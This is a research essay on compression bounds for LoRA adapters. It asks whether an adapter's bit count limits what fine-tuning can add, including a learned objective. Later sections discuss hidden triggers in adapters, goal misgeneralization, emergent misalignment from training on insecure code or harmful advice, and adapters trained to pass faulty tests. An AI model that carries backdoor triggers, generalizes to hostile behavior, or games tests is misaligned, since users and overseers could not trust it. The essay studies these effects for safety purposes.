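TinyLoRA limits the size of an adapter before training. David and colleagues instead trained ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapters and then compressed them, to find out how many bits were necessary to preserve the result. Let $L_0$ be the base model's loss on held-out examples, $L_{\mathrm{raw}}$ the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and $L_r$ the loss after compression to $r$ bits per adapter value. The share of the gain that survives is

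$$\mathrm{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{raw}}}.$$

The behavioral rate $R^\star(0.90)$ is the smallest measured $r$ for which this share is at least 90%. For example, if fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the loss with the compressed adapter could be at most 0.64. David and colleagues measured $r$ from the size of the saved file, including everything needed to decode it. They rounded the adapter's values row by row, and to get below one bit per value they also removed some of its 16 rank-one components.

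The rate depends heavily on the base model. For the same mathematics data, it was 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model can also change how datasets rank by rate. David and colleagues fine-tuned seven base models on the same three datasets, one of which teaches a model to attach standard XBRL labels to items in financial reports. The XBRL adapters had the lowest rate on six of the base models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics adapters had a lower rate. No measure of the data alone can account for this, since it would rank the datasets the same way for every base model.

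The mathematics version of Qwen has less to learn about mathematics, but it does not necessarily need fewer bits. The rate refers to 90% of the gain, and when the gain is small, that 90% may consist of fine adjustments that are hard to compress. The evidence for this is weak. In 24 training conditions on Mistral-7B, smaller gains went with higher rates, but the correlation was only −0.31.

David and colleagues also tried to predict the rate before any training, using the gradients that each example produces in the base model. Their statistic measured how large these gradients were and how many directions they covered. It ranked the conditions well on Mistral-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and moderately on Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.59. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the versions they had fixed in advance had correlations of −0.1 and −0.4.

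After training, prediction was much easier. David and colleagues multiplied each uncompressed update by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and recorded the smallest factor $\alpha_{90}$ that preserved 90% of the gain. Rounding an update to one bit per value also shrinks it along its original direction, by a factor $\gamma$ that anyone can calculate from the weights. Keeping a fraction $p$ of the rank-one components at one bit per value then costs about $p$ bits per original value and acts like scaling the whole update by $p\gamma$. Setting $p\gamma = \alpha_{90}$ gives

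$$R^\star(0.90) \approx \frac{\alpha_{90}}{\gamma}.$$

An update that keeps its gain at 30% of its size, with $\gamma = 0.6$, would therefore need about half a bit per value. The rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per value for 42 adapters on five base models that were not used to choose it. David and colleagues had already measured those adapters' rates when they formulated the rule, so it still needs to be tested on new adapters.

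If the rule holds, the behavioral rate largely measures how much larger than necessary training made the update. Another of their results supports this. Training on the same data for 16 times as many steps lowered the rate but hardly changed the held-out gain, so the difference in bits must come from the training run.

### The choice of code

The bit count also depends on the code, and a sensible criterion can select a very poor one. David and colleagues compared several codes on the same Mistral-7B adapters, which improved GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 points before compression. Relative error is the size of the error in the compressed weights divided by the size of the weights.

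| Code | Bits per value | Relative error | Share of the accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, one of them exactly zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Adaptive, may drop whole rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Uniform, one bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform, two bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |

The adaptive code allocates bits to minimize the error in the weights. In the table's second row, its error was lower than the uniform code's at almost the same size, but it destroyed nearly all of the gain. It had saved bits by dropping rows of weights that contributed little to the weight error but a lot to the model's behavior. When David and colleagues required it to keep every row, the difference disappeared.

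A small error in the weights can do a lot of damage if the model's output is sensitive to changes in that direction. If $e$ is the error and the gain is near its maximum, the damage is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}e^\top H e$, where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly performance falls in each direction. The ordinary measure of weight error treats all directions alike. The damage also depends on which layers contain the error, since lowering the precision of the last third of the layers did more damage than lowering it elsewhere with the same total number of bits.

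### Compressing a trained adapter

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7B model has about 40 million values, so at 0.41 bits per value it compresses to about 16.4 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Bounding the gap at ten points would then require about 570 million examples, or 1.4 billion at 1.03 bits per value. David and colleagues used at most 32,000 examples in their experiments that varied the amount of mathematics data.

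The 2-megabyte file is more than 2,000 times as large as the mathematics student of Zhu, Alur and Kang. Some of the difference arises because the behavioral rate is based on the loss on the text of worked solutions, whereas the student only has to get the answer right. But much of it probably comes from the order of training and compression. Ordinary LoRA training doesn't favor updates that compress well, and it can spread the useful change over millions of values, which David and colleagues then round without any further training. Training only 13 numbers, or continuing to train with the rounding in place, lets the remaining numbers compensate for what the code cannot represent.

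Training a tiny adapter from the start has the opposite weakness, because it may miss good adapters that exist. In experiments with deliberately corrupted data, David and colleagues compressed adapters trained at several ranks, all to rank 1 and one bit per value. Those trained at rank 1 reached about 60% accuracy on GSM8K, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached 78% to 81%. The large teachers in the RLVR experiments may have helped for a similar reason.

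### How much the training data contain

David and colleagues tested whether code length grows with the amount of information in the training data. They varied the number of different examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of reworded mathematics problems, between 2,000 and 32,000. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each example fewer times when there were more of them. The behavioral rate rose with the number of different examples. It also tended to rise when they kept the number of examples at 8,000 but drew them from more original problems. Rewordings of the same problem therefore add less to the adapter than new problems do.

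A higher rate does not necessarily weaken the guarantee, because more independent examples also permit a longer code. The guarantee weakens only if the code grows faster than this permitted length. A dataset that consists mostly of rewordings permits a shorter code than its size suggests.

The relation holds only within one dataset and one base model. In a synthetic experiment, David and colleagues taught a model 128 arbitrary pairings of items with 16 labels. They varied the number of random bits that determined the labels from 4 to 512 by changing the rule that generated them. A method based on prequential coding ranked the bit counts correctly and estimated them to within a factor of 3.5. The behavioral rates followed no such simple order.

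A more direct approach is to measure how much an adapter stores about particular examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* does this with sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence carries 704 bits, and nothing learned from other sequences helps to predict it. If the fine-tuned model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. The experimenters added sequences until the total stored bits stopped rising, and took that total as the adapter's capacity.

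The capacity per trained number depends on where in the model those numbers are. The experiment compared adapters of about 37,000 numbers each on a base model of 2.2 million parameters. An adapter on the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06 bits per number. An adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03 bits. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was much larger, 2.27 against 0.53 bits, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. Capacity also depends on rank. A rank-16 adapter on all layers stored 3.40 bits per number, and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Longer training raised every measurement, so these are lower limits on capacity.

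An adapter stored only 0.71 bits of random data per number on a randomly initialized base model, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one, because the random model's output layer was scaled too weakly to give any token a high probability. When training could also adjust one number that multiplied all the output scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on the random base and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Pretraining therefore gave the adapter no extra capacity for random data, although the experiments of Morris and colleagues suggest that it greatly reduces the bits needed for a useful skill.

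Ordinary fine-tuning uses very little of this capacity. The same work trained rank-4 adapters with 2.2 million numbers on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either imitation or GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly more. The information an adapter stored about its particular training additions was measured as how much better it encoded their answers than unseen ones, minus the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. By this measure, imitation stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57. At two bits per number, the adapter could have stored more than 4 million bits.

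The methods differed more sharply on secrets that the experimenters planted in the training data, such as a random code assigned to a fictitious user. Imitation stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of 1,536 sampled answers were correct. In the addition task, by contrast, the base model often produced the right answer, so GRPO could reinforce it and store some information about it.

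These results support the idea that reinforcement learning absorbs less detail from its data, but they don't explain the whole difference in Morris and colleagues' experiments. A few hundred bits about individual additions are far too few to account for updates with a million numbers. But GSM8K solutions are much longer than the answer to an addition, and imitation has to learn their style as well as their content.

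Memorized bits and the behavioral rate also measure different things. Storing a secret code doesn't make an adapter better at held-out problems, so a compressed version could lose the code and still keep 90% of the gain. Repeated exposure can move the two measures in opposite directions. With imitation, the adapter stored 4.5 of an eight-digit code's 26.4 bits when the code appeared once, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. But in David and colleagues' experiments, more training steps on the same mathematics data lowered the behavioral rate.

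### The geometry of the loss

Rounding the weights does little damage if many nearby settings work almost equally well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to description length. Near a trained model, the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the model's falls roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying a region of that size therefore takes about $\lambda \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.

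With two weights and an excess loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss depends only on $w_1$, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. For $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}024$, the first model takes about 10 bits and the second about 5, although both have two weights. A model with $d$ weights and no such redundancy has $\lambda = d/2$, and neural networks can have much lower values. Spread evenly over the weights, the necessary precision is about

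$$b^\star(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose length follows $\lambda$ in this way as the amount of data grows. Their argument for ordinary rounding is less formal, because it compares only the volumes of the rounding cell and the low-loss region, and a cell can have a small enough volume without fitting inside.

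Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. They estimated $\lambda$ separately by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss increased. Models with higher estimates of $\lambda$ needed more levels. Over a large range of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relation with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the number of bits grows linearly with $\lambda$, but they describe the linear relation sometimes in bits and sometimes in levels. Over a narrow range, the two relations are hard to tell apart. The estimates of $\lambda$ are also sensitive to the estimation settings, and nobody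 knows the true values for large models.

If the same geometry applies to adapters, it would help explain why one dataset can need very different numbers of bits on two base models. The adapter acts through the base model's frozen weights, so those weights influence how far each adapter value can move before the loss rises. The coefficient is also specific to a particular setting of the weights, so two adapters with the same loss can require different precision. But Urdshals and colleagues measured whole pretrained models, and they say it is unclear how a pretrained model's effective dimension relates to the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning.

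## Learned objective or fitted data

An adapter's bits can be read as a limit on the complexity of a learned goal (the objective reading) or only as a description of a fit to one distribution (the fit reading). Under both readings, a counting argument proves that a short adapter cannot have done well by storing its training labels.

### What a short adapter rules out

Suppose the labels of $m$ examples are coin flips, so that nothing in the inputs predicts them. A hypothesis that errs on a share $e$ of the examples determines their labels once someone lists its mistakes. There are at most about $2^{mH(e)}$ such lists, where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. Since at most $2^k$ hypotheses have codewords of $k$ bits or fewer, together they come this close to at most $2^{k+mH(e)}$ of the $2^m$ possible labelings. The chance that any of them fits the coin flips is therefore at most

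$$2^{\,k - m(1-H(e))}.$$

Fitting random labels on $m$ examples with error $e$ takes about $m(1-H(e))$ bits. For QQP's 363,846 question pairs and an error of 20%, this is about 101,000 bits.

QQP's labels are not evenly split, however, so a fairer comparison shuffles the existing labels among the pairs. This keeps the share of duplicates at 36.9% and lowers the requirement to $m(H(0.369)-H(e))$. The training error behind the QQP bound is unknown, but the conclusion is the same for any plausible value:

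| Assumed training error | Bits needed to fit shuffled labels | Largest code consistent with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 346,000 | 130,000 |
| 10% | 175,000 | 67,000 |
| 20% | 83,000 | 24,400 |
| 30% | 25,000 | 2,900 |

In every row, the adapter is far too short to have fitted labels unrelated to the questions, so it must use a regularity that connects the questions to their labels. The guarantee for new pairs means this regularity holds across the distribution.

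Lotfi, Goldblum, Wilson and their colleagues take such results as evidence of real structure in the data. Their bounds became worse or vacuous when they shuffled labels, pixels or words. Goldblum and colleagues generalized the argument in their 2023 paper *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The no-free-lunch theorems state that no learner beats any other on average over all possible datasets, but almost all of those datasets are incompressible noise, whereas real ones are highly structured. They argue that neural networks favor simple solutions and therefore suit real data in general. They also showed that networks designed for images can compress datasets from unrelated domains.

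This is a convincing argument against memorization, but the regularity may still be a shortcut. If most duplicate questions share unusual words, then counting shared words is a real regularity with a short code, and the argument gives no way to tell whether the model does this or compares what the questions mean.

### How much of an objective fits into an adapter

The case that fine-tuning adds a learned objective starts from the same count. The mathematics adapter of Zhu and colleagues is 7,726 bits, or 966 bytes, so fine-tuning can't have written a private instruction of 2,000 random bytes into it. A secret trigger of five tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes 83 bits to specify, so the adapter has room for about 90 such triggers but not 1,000. This limit is useful to anyone who suspects an adapter contains hidden instructions, and it holds for every kind of input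 because it applies to what the file can contain.

To get from the size of the file to the complexity of an objective requires a further step. Suppose a program $E$ could read the base model $W_0$ and the adapter and print the model's objective $G$. Then

$$K(G \mid W_0) \le C(h) + K(E) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The objective could be no more complex, given the base model, than the adapter and the extraction program together. Nobody has such a program for language models. If it had to contain a detailed theory of what counts as a goal, $K(E)$ could be much larger than 7,726 bits, and the inequality would be nearly empty.

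The limit is also only relative to the base model. The message "play chess" is short, but it is enough to start a complicated game if the receiver knows the rules. Similarly, a few bits could direct a model toward an elaborate goal that it already represents because people have written about it. A short adapter therefore means that fine-tuning added little to the specification of the objective, but the objective may be as complicated as anything in the pretraining data.

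In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity does not solve the extraction problem either. Their paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, splits an agent's behavior into a reward function, which says what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Three degenerate explanations are always available:

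- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, and its reward is the opposite.
- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply produces the behavior.

Each of these explanations takes only slightly more bits than a description of the behavior itself, and no explanation can take appreciably fewer. The explanation that people would consider correct is therefore not appreciably shorter than the others, and may well be longer. Choosing it requires assumptions about how the agent plans, which we can't infer from its behavior.

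This result applies to someone who knows only the agent's behavior. A researcher who can also inspect a language model's internal computation has more evidence, and understanding how the base model plans would rule out some explanations of what fine-tuning changed. The adapter's length would add little to this evidence, which would come from studying the model's internals.

### Agreement in training and disagreement elsewhere

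Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be two models that respond identically to every input the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ can produce. Then $R(h_A) = R(h_B)$, even if they respond differently to other inputs. If their codes are also the same length, the bound is the same for both.

Experiments in reinforcement learning have produced policies of this kind. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far end of every training level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

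Shah and colleagues, also in 2022, found a similar pattern in the language model Gopher. They prompted it with examples of an assistant that evaluates arithmetic expressions and first asks for the values of unknown variables. Every example had unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first". Given an expression without unknowns, Gopher asked an unnecessary question before answering. It learned from the prompt without any change to its weights, so there was no adapter to measure, but fine-tuning on the same examples would leave the same ambiguity.

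Models that behave differently can have the same loss even on the training distribution. A unit test runs a program and checks its output, so a correct program and one with an additional harmful function can both earn full reward. The guarantee also does not cover the reward used in training. In the Text-to-SQL experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher a reward of −1 for an unreadable answer and 0 for a wrong one, but they computed the bound for accuracy.

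A bound on average error also leaves room for rare exceptions. The guaranteed accuracy for Text-to-SQL was 56%, which leaves the model's behavior unrestricted in the other 44% of cases. Even a bound close to zero error would allow arbitrary behavior on rare enough inputs. If a trigger occurs in one prompt per million, the model's response to it changes the error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, and a sample of 456,285 mathematics prompts has about a 63% chance of not containing it. Describing the exception takes extra bits, but 100 more bits would widen the mathematics gap by less than 0.1 percentage points. A worst-case loss would address this, but a compression bound on average loss cannot provide a worst-case guarantee, because the sample may contain no example of the exception.

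### Whose simplicity

The experimenter chooses the code that determines the prior $P(h)$, and gradient descent does not depend on that choice. A short codeword therefore gives a strong bound, but it does not establish that training selected the model for its simplicity.

In *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (2025), Picard-Weibel and colleagues found that the best guarantee a PAC-Bayes bound can give depends only on how the risk is distributed among hypotheses drawn from the prior. A good guarantee is therefore possible only if the prior already gives enough weight to models that perform well. They conclude that this weakens the claim that PAC-Bayes bounds explain generalization, since much of the explanation lies in the prior.

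In a simple code for fine-tuning, the sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate the same long numbered list of random adapters, and the sender transmits the number of the first one that reaches the required accuracy. If one adapter in 1,000 succeeds, the first success will usually be in the first few thousand entries, and its number takes about 10 bits. The length of the message measures how common successful adapters are around this base model. If 90% of the successful adapters use a shortcut, the first one on the list probably uses it too, but its number alone does not show this.

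Code length could provide evidence about objectives, but one would have to group the successful adapters by their behavior outside the training distribution and compare the total prior weight of each group. An objective shared by many successful adapters would then be simpler relative to that prior. A published bound gives the code length of only one adapter, so it doesn't include this comparison.

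### What transfers after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues state that their compression guarantee fails when the distribution changes. If labelled data from the new distribution are available, their bound for held-out tests applies instead, and it does not depend on the adapter's length.

They applied the bound to each of their four adapters in the three domains it had not been trained on. Nine of the twelve guaranteed accuracies exceeded the base model's measured accuracy. The mathematics adapter transferred best, improving in every other domain and most in general knowledge, by 25.9 points. The worst result was for the Text-to-SQL adapter on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. Since these guarantees are about 2.4 points below the measured accuracies, the actual loss was under two points.

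The mathematics and Text-to-SQL adapters have nearly the same code length, so code length cannot explain why they transfer differently. The difference could come from answer format rather than from different objectives. The mathematics and general-knowledge checks both look for an answer in the same kind of box, so an adapter that learned to use the box would score higher in both domains. Text-to-SQL requires its own pair of tags, and no adapter from another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% there.

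Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much weaker transfer. They compared 18 public models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Individual results varied widely. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while five of the 18 models did relatively better outside their training domains. The medians show the same pattern as the averages, with a gain of 1.7 points in the training domains and a loss of 2.5 elsewhere.

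Because those models differ in data and methods, Hu and colleagues also trained three models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could already reason at length. Each was trained on 40,000 problems from one domain. None improved significantly across the other domains taken together. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either mathematics or programming reduced accuracy on knowledge-intensive questions. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved in mathematics but became worse in its own domain. The gap between gains inside and outside the training domain grew during the first pass over the data and then leveled off.

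Transfer evidently depends on the starting model, so the results of Hu and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that the limited transfer is inherent to reinforcement learning. When they repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere. The starting model may also help explain why Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematics training produced a large gain in general knowledge, since their base model had more to learn about the required answer format.

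These experiments support the fitted-data reading in that a guarantee for mathematics is little guide to performance on law. They are weaker evidence about objectives. A model that gets worse at legal questions may have lost some ability, whereas the CoinRun agents were still capable but went to the wrong place. Testing for a learned objective requires inputs on which the model is competent enough to pursue either candidate objective, and accuracy alone cannot show which one it pursued.

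### Adapters trained on mismatched explanations

If compression separated a general skill from the accidents of a training set, a compressed adapter might do better than the original. David and colleagues found a case where one did. They took questions from MetaMathQA and paired each with the worked explanation of a different problem, but kept its own correct final answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 such examples lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then removed half of the adapter's rank-one components and rounded the rest to one bit per value, without further training. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, almost the same as the 83.2% from an adapter trained on correctly matched explanations.

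On the objective reading, this happened because the update contained both something useful, such as how to approach and finish a problem, and a habit of writing irrelevant explanations. The useful part had a shorter description, so it survived compression. In support of this account, David and colleagues found that the strongest components of the update were harmful and that weaker ones in the middle of the ranking were helpful.

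Further experiments on the same corrupted adapters complicate the account. The accuracies are averages over three training runs:

| Version of the corrupted adapter | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits per value | 23.8% |
| Complete, one bit per value | 65.1% |
| Strongest component only, 16 bits per value | 42.8% |
| Strongest component only, one bit per value | 83.2% |
| Random rank-one projection, 16 bits per value | 80.1% |

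The strongest component harmed the model at full precision but helped at one bit. A random projection, which is not chosen to capture useful content, worked nearly as well. Scaling down the strongest component at full precision also recovered most of the accuracy, so much of the effect comes from making the update smaller. A simple quadratic approximation shows why this can help: if moving a little way along the update improves the model but moving the whole way overshoots, some intermediate distance is better than either no update or the full one. Coarse rounding still did slightly better than scaled versions of the same size.

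None of these adapters is small enough for a useful guarantee. With 32,000 examples, an adapter can be at most about 900 bits to guarantee a generalization gap of no more than ten points, and the smallest is 0.40 megabytes, or about 3.2 million bits. A guarantee based on the training loss would also apply to how well the model predicts mismatched explanations, which is the wrong quantity.

The results outside GSM8K are more informative about the two readings. David and colleagues compared the compressed corrupted adapter with one trained on clean data on 72 tests of varying similarity to GSM8K. On GSM8K the two were almost equal, at 81.4% and 81.0%. On harder mathematics, the compressed adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy and the clean one only 44%. So two adapters for the same base model can have nearly equal accuracy on one test and very different accuracy on related ones.

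Part of that difference probably comes from the answer format. On four-option high-school mathematics questions, the base model scored 55.6%, the compressed adapter 41.9% and the clean adapter 1.1%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the clean adapter must usually have failed to answer with a letter. The test allowed only 32 tokens, which a model trained to write out full solutions could easily exceed. On MATH-500, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, the three scores were much closer: 58.5%, 59.0% and 49.5%. Reducing the clean update to a comparable size did not remove the difference, so size alone does not explain it. David and colleagues caution that the experiment does not establish a general link between shorter descriptions and better behavior on other distributions.

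### Narrow training with broad effects

Poor transfer is only one way a model can differ outside its training distribution. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when they kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching a security class. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, so the wider change depended on what writing that code implied about the assistant.

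Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect later that year in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using text containing bad medical advice and other harmful recommendations. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to produce it in a model with 14 billion parameters. Such an adapter has on the order of 20,000 numbers, which at 16 bits each is still much too large for a useful bound from a few thousand examples. But it confines the update to one direction in one weight matrix, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small update must have a narrow effect.

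In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why training produces the broad change when the data require only bad medical advice. They penalized any change in the model's answers outside the training domain and obtained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, so training could reach the narrow solution. But the broad solution achieved a lower loss for an update of the same size and withstood random disturbances better.

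Both properties suggest a shorter code, since an update that tolerates disturbances can also tolerate coarser rounding. This is the best available evidence for a version of the objective reading. Relative to a pretrained model, a general disposition such as "give harmful answers" may be easier to specify than "give harmful answers only about medicine". Training would then favor the general disposition for a reason related to description length. However, Soligo, Turner and colleagues measured loss, size and robustness rather than code length, and the two adapters might rank differently by code length.

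Emergent misalignment also shows why the guarantee is still about fit. A bound computed from medical questions would limit how often each model departs from the bad advice in its training data. The bound would apply to both the broad and the narrow model, and the broad model would have the better guarantee if it had the shorter code. "Objective" may also be too strong a word, since a model that gives harmful answers to a fifth of the selected questions could be imitating a type of character in some contexts without consistently pursuing anything.

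### A code written in features

The bits of a TinyLoRA adapter encode coordinates of random combinations, so no one can read a goal from them. A code whose symbols had meanings might be more informative, and sparse autoencoders could supply such symbols. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state at some layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to recognizable topics or concepts.

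*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bases a generalization bound on such a dictionary. It replaces the state at one layer with a reconstruction from at most 64 features per token, chosen from a permitted pool of $P$ features. The union bound covers all $\binom{D}{P}$ possible pools, where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries. Further terms account for the difference in loss between the original model and its reconstruction, and for inputs that need a feature outside the pool.

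With 70,000 test sequences, their bound for the smallest GPT-2 was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The pool contained 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. Choosing it therefore amounts to deciding which 177 features to leave out, which says very little about the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal nevertheless use the estimate

$$\ln\binom{D}{P} \le P\ln\frac{eD}{P},$$

which gives about 24,600 nats here, although the exact logarithm is only about 1,050. Their theorem also permits the exact value, which would lower the penalty for the choice of pool from 7.0 to 1.4 bits and the whole bound to about 9.3. The estimate is largest when the pool contains the entire dictionary, where only one choice exists and the true penalty is zero. It is therefore a poor measure of how concisely the model represents its data.

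Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter guarantee. They defend their version as a structural explanation and propose using the active features to detect unfamiliar inputs. On random tokens, the term for features outside GPT-2's pool rose from 0.23 to 1.93 bits. Such a warning could alert users that the guarantee may no longer apply, but it would not identify the model's objective. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) also uses the autoencoder to build a stand-in for a frozen language model, so it too concerns the whole model rather than the change from a base model.

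A feature code for fine-tuning would instead list the features that the adapter strengthens or weakens, and by how much. Naming 20 features from a dictionary of 24,576 and giving each an 8-bit amount takes about 390 bits. If an update that simple could reproduce the gain from fine-tuning, about 14,000 examples would be enough to bound the generalization gap at ten percentage points, and people could read the message. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives some reason for optimism. It compared a model's features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that a feature associated with toxic characters in text strongly influenced the resulting broad misalignment. Changing that feature's strength could increase or suppress the misalignment.

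Even then, the labels would need testing. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, but it may act differently on texts they have not examined. Researchers could form hypotheses about an objective more easily from a list of features than from a list of random coordinates, but they would need to test the model on new inputs to find out which hypothesis was right.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

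The missing comparison is between adapters that perform equally well in training but differ in a known way elsewhere. For example, one adapter could learn to write correct programs and another to make tests pass. Both would score equally well in training if the tests were sound, but they would behave differently on diagnostic tasks with a faulty test that only an incorrect program passes.

The experiment could proceed as follows:

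1. Fix the base model, the family of adapters and the code, and write new programming tasks so that the base model cannot have seen them.
2. Train some adapters to write correct programs on the diagnostic tasks, and others to pass the faulty tests. Both groups must also reach the same accuracy on the ordinary tasks.
3. Compress adapters of each kind as far as possible while they keep both their accuracy and their diagnostic behavior. Call the shortest lengths found $C_A$ for correct programs and $C_B$ for passing tests.
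4. Train many new adapters on the ordinary tasks alone, with several methods and random seeds, and use fresh diagnostic tasks to determine which objective each one follows, if either.
5. Repeat everything with base models for which the order of $C_A$ and $C_B$ is reversed.

If training usually produces the objective with the shorter code, and switches to the other objective when the order of the code lengths is reversed, then description length is informative about learned objectives. If the objective that training produces is unrelated to the two lengths, the fit reading is correct, and the bits describe only performance on the training distribution. Many adapters might also behave inconsistently on the diagnostic tasks, in which case neither objective describes them. Step 4 should test each adapter before and after compression, because the experiments with mismatched explanations show that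 compression can change behavior.

The generalization bound could not replace this comparison, because a difference in adapter length that hardly affects the guarantee could decide which objective the model learns. Suppose the shortest adapter for writing correct programs takes 900 bits and the shortest for passing tests takes 880. With 500,000 training tasks, the 20-bit difference changes the guaranteed accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. But if training produced adapters with probability proportional to $2^{-C(h)}$, it would produce the shorter one about a million times as often as the longer one.

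Such a small difference is hard to measure because every code length is only an upper limit, and a better search might reverse the order. Very small adapters would avoid this problem. A TinyLoRA adapter with one trained 16-bit number has 65,536 possible settings, few enough to test them all on a modest set of tasks. Experimenters could count how many settings do well on the ordinary tasks and how many of those follow each objective. This works only if such a small family contains successful adapters of both kinds, which may require a base model that a small change can already switch between the two behaviors.
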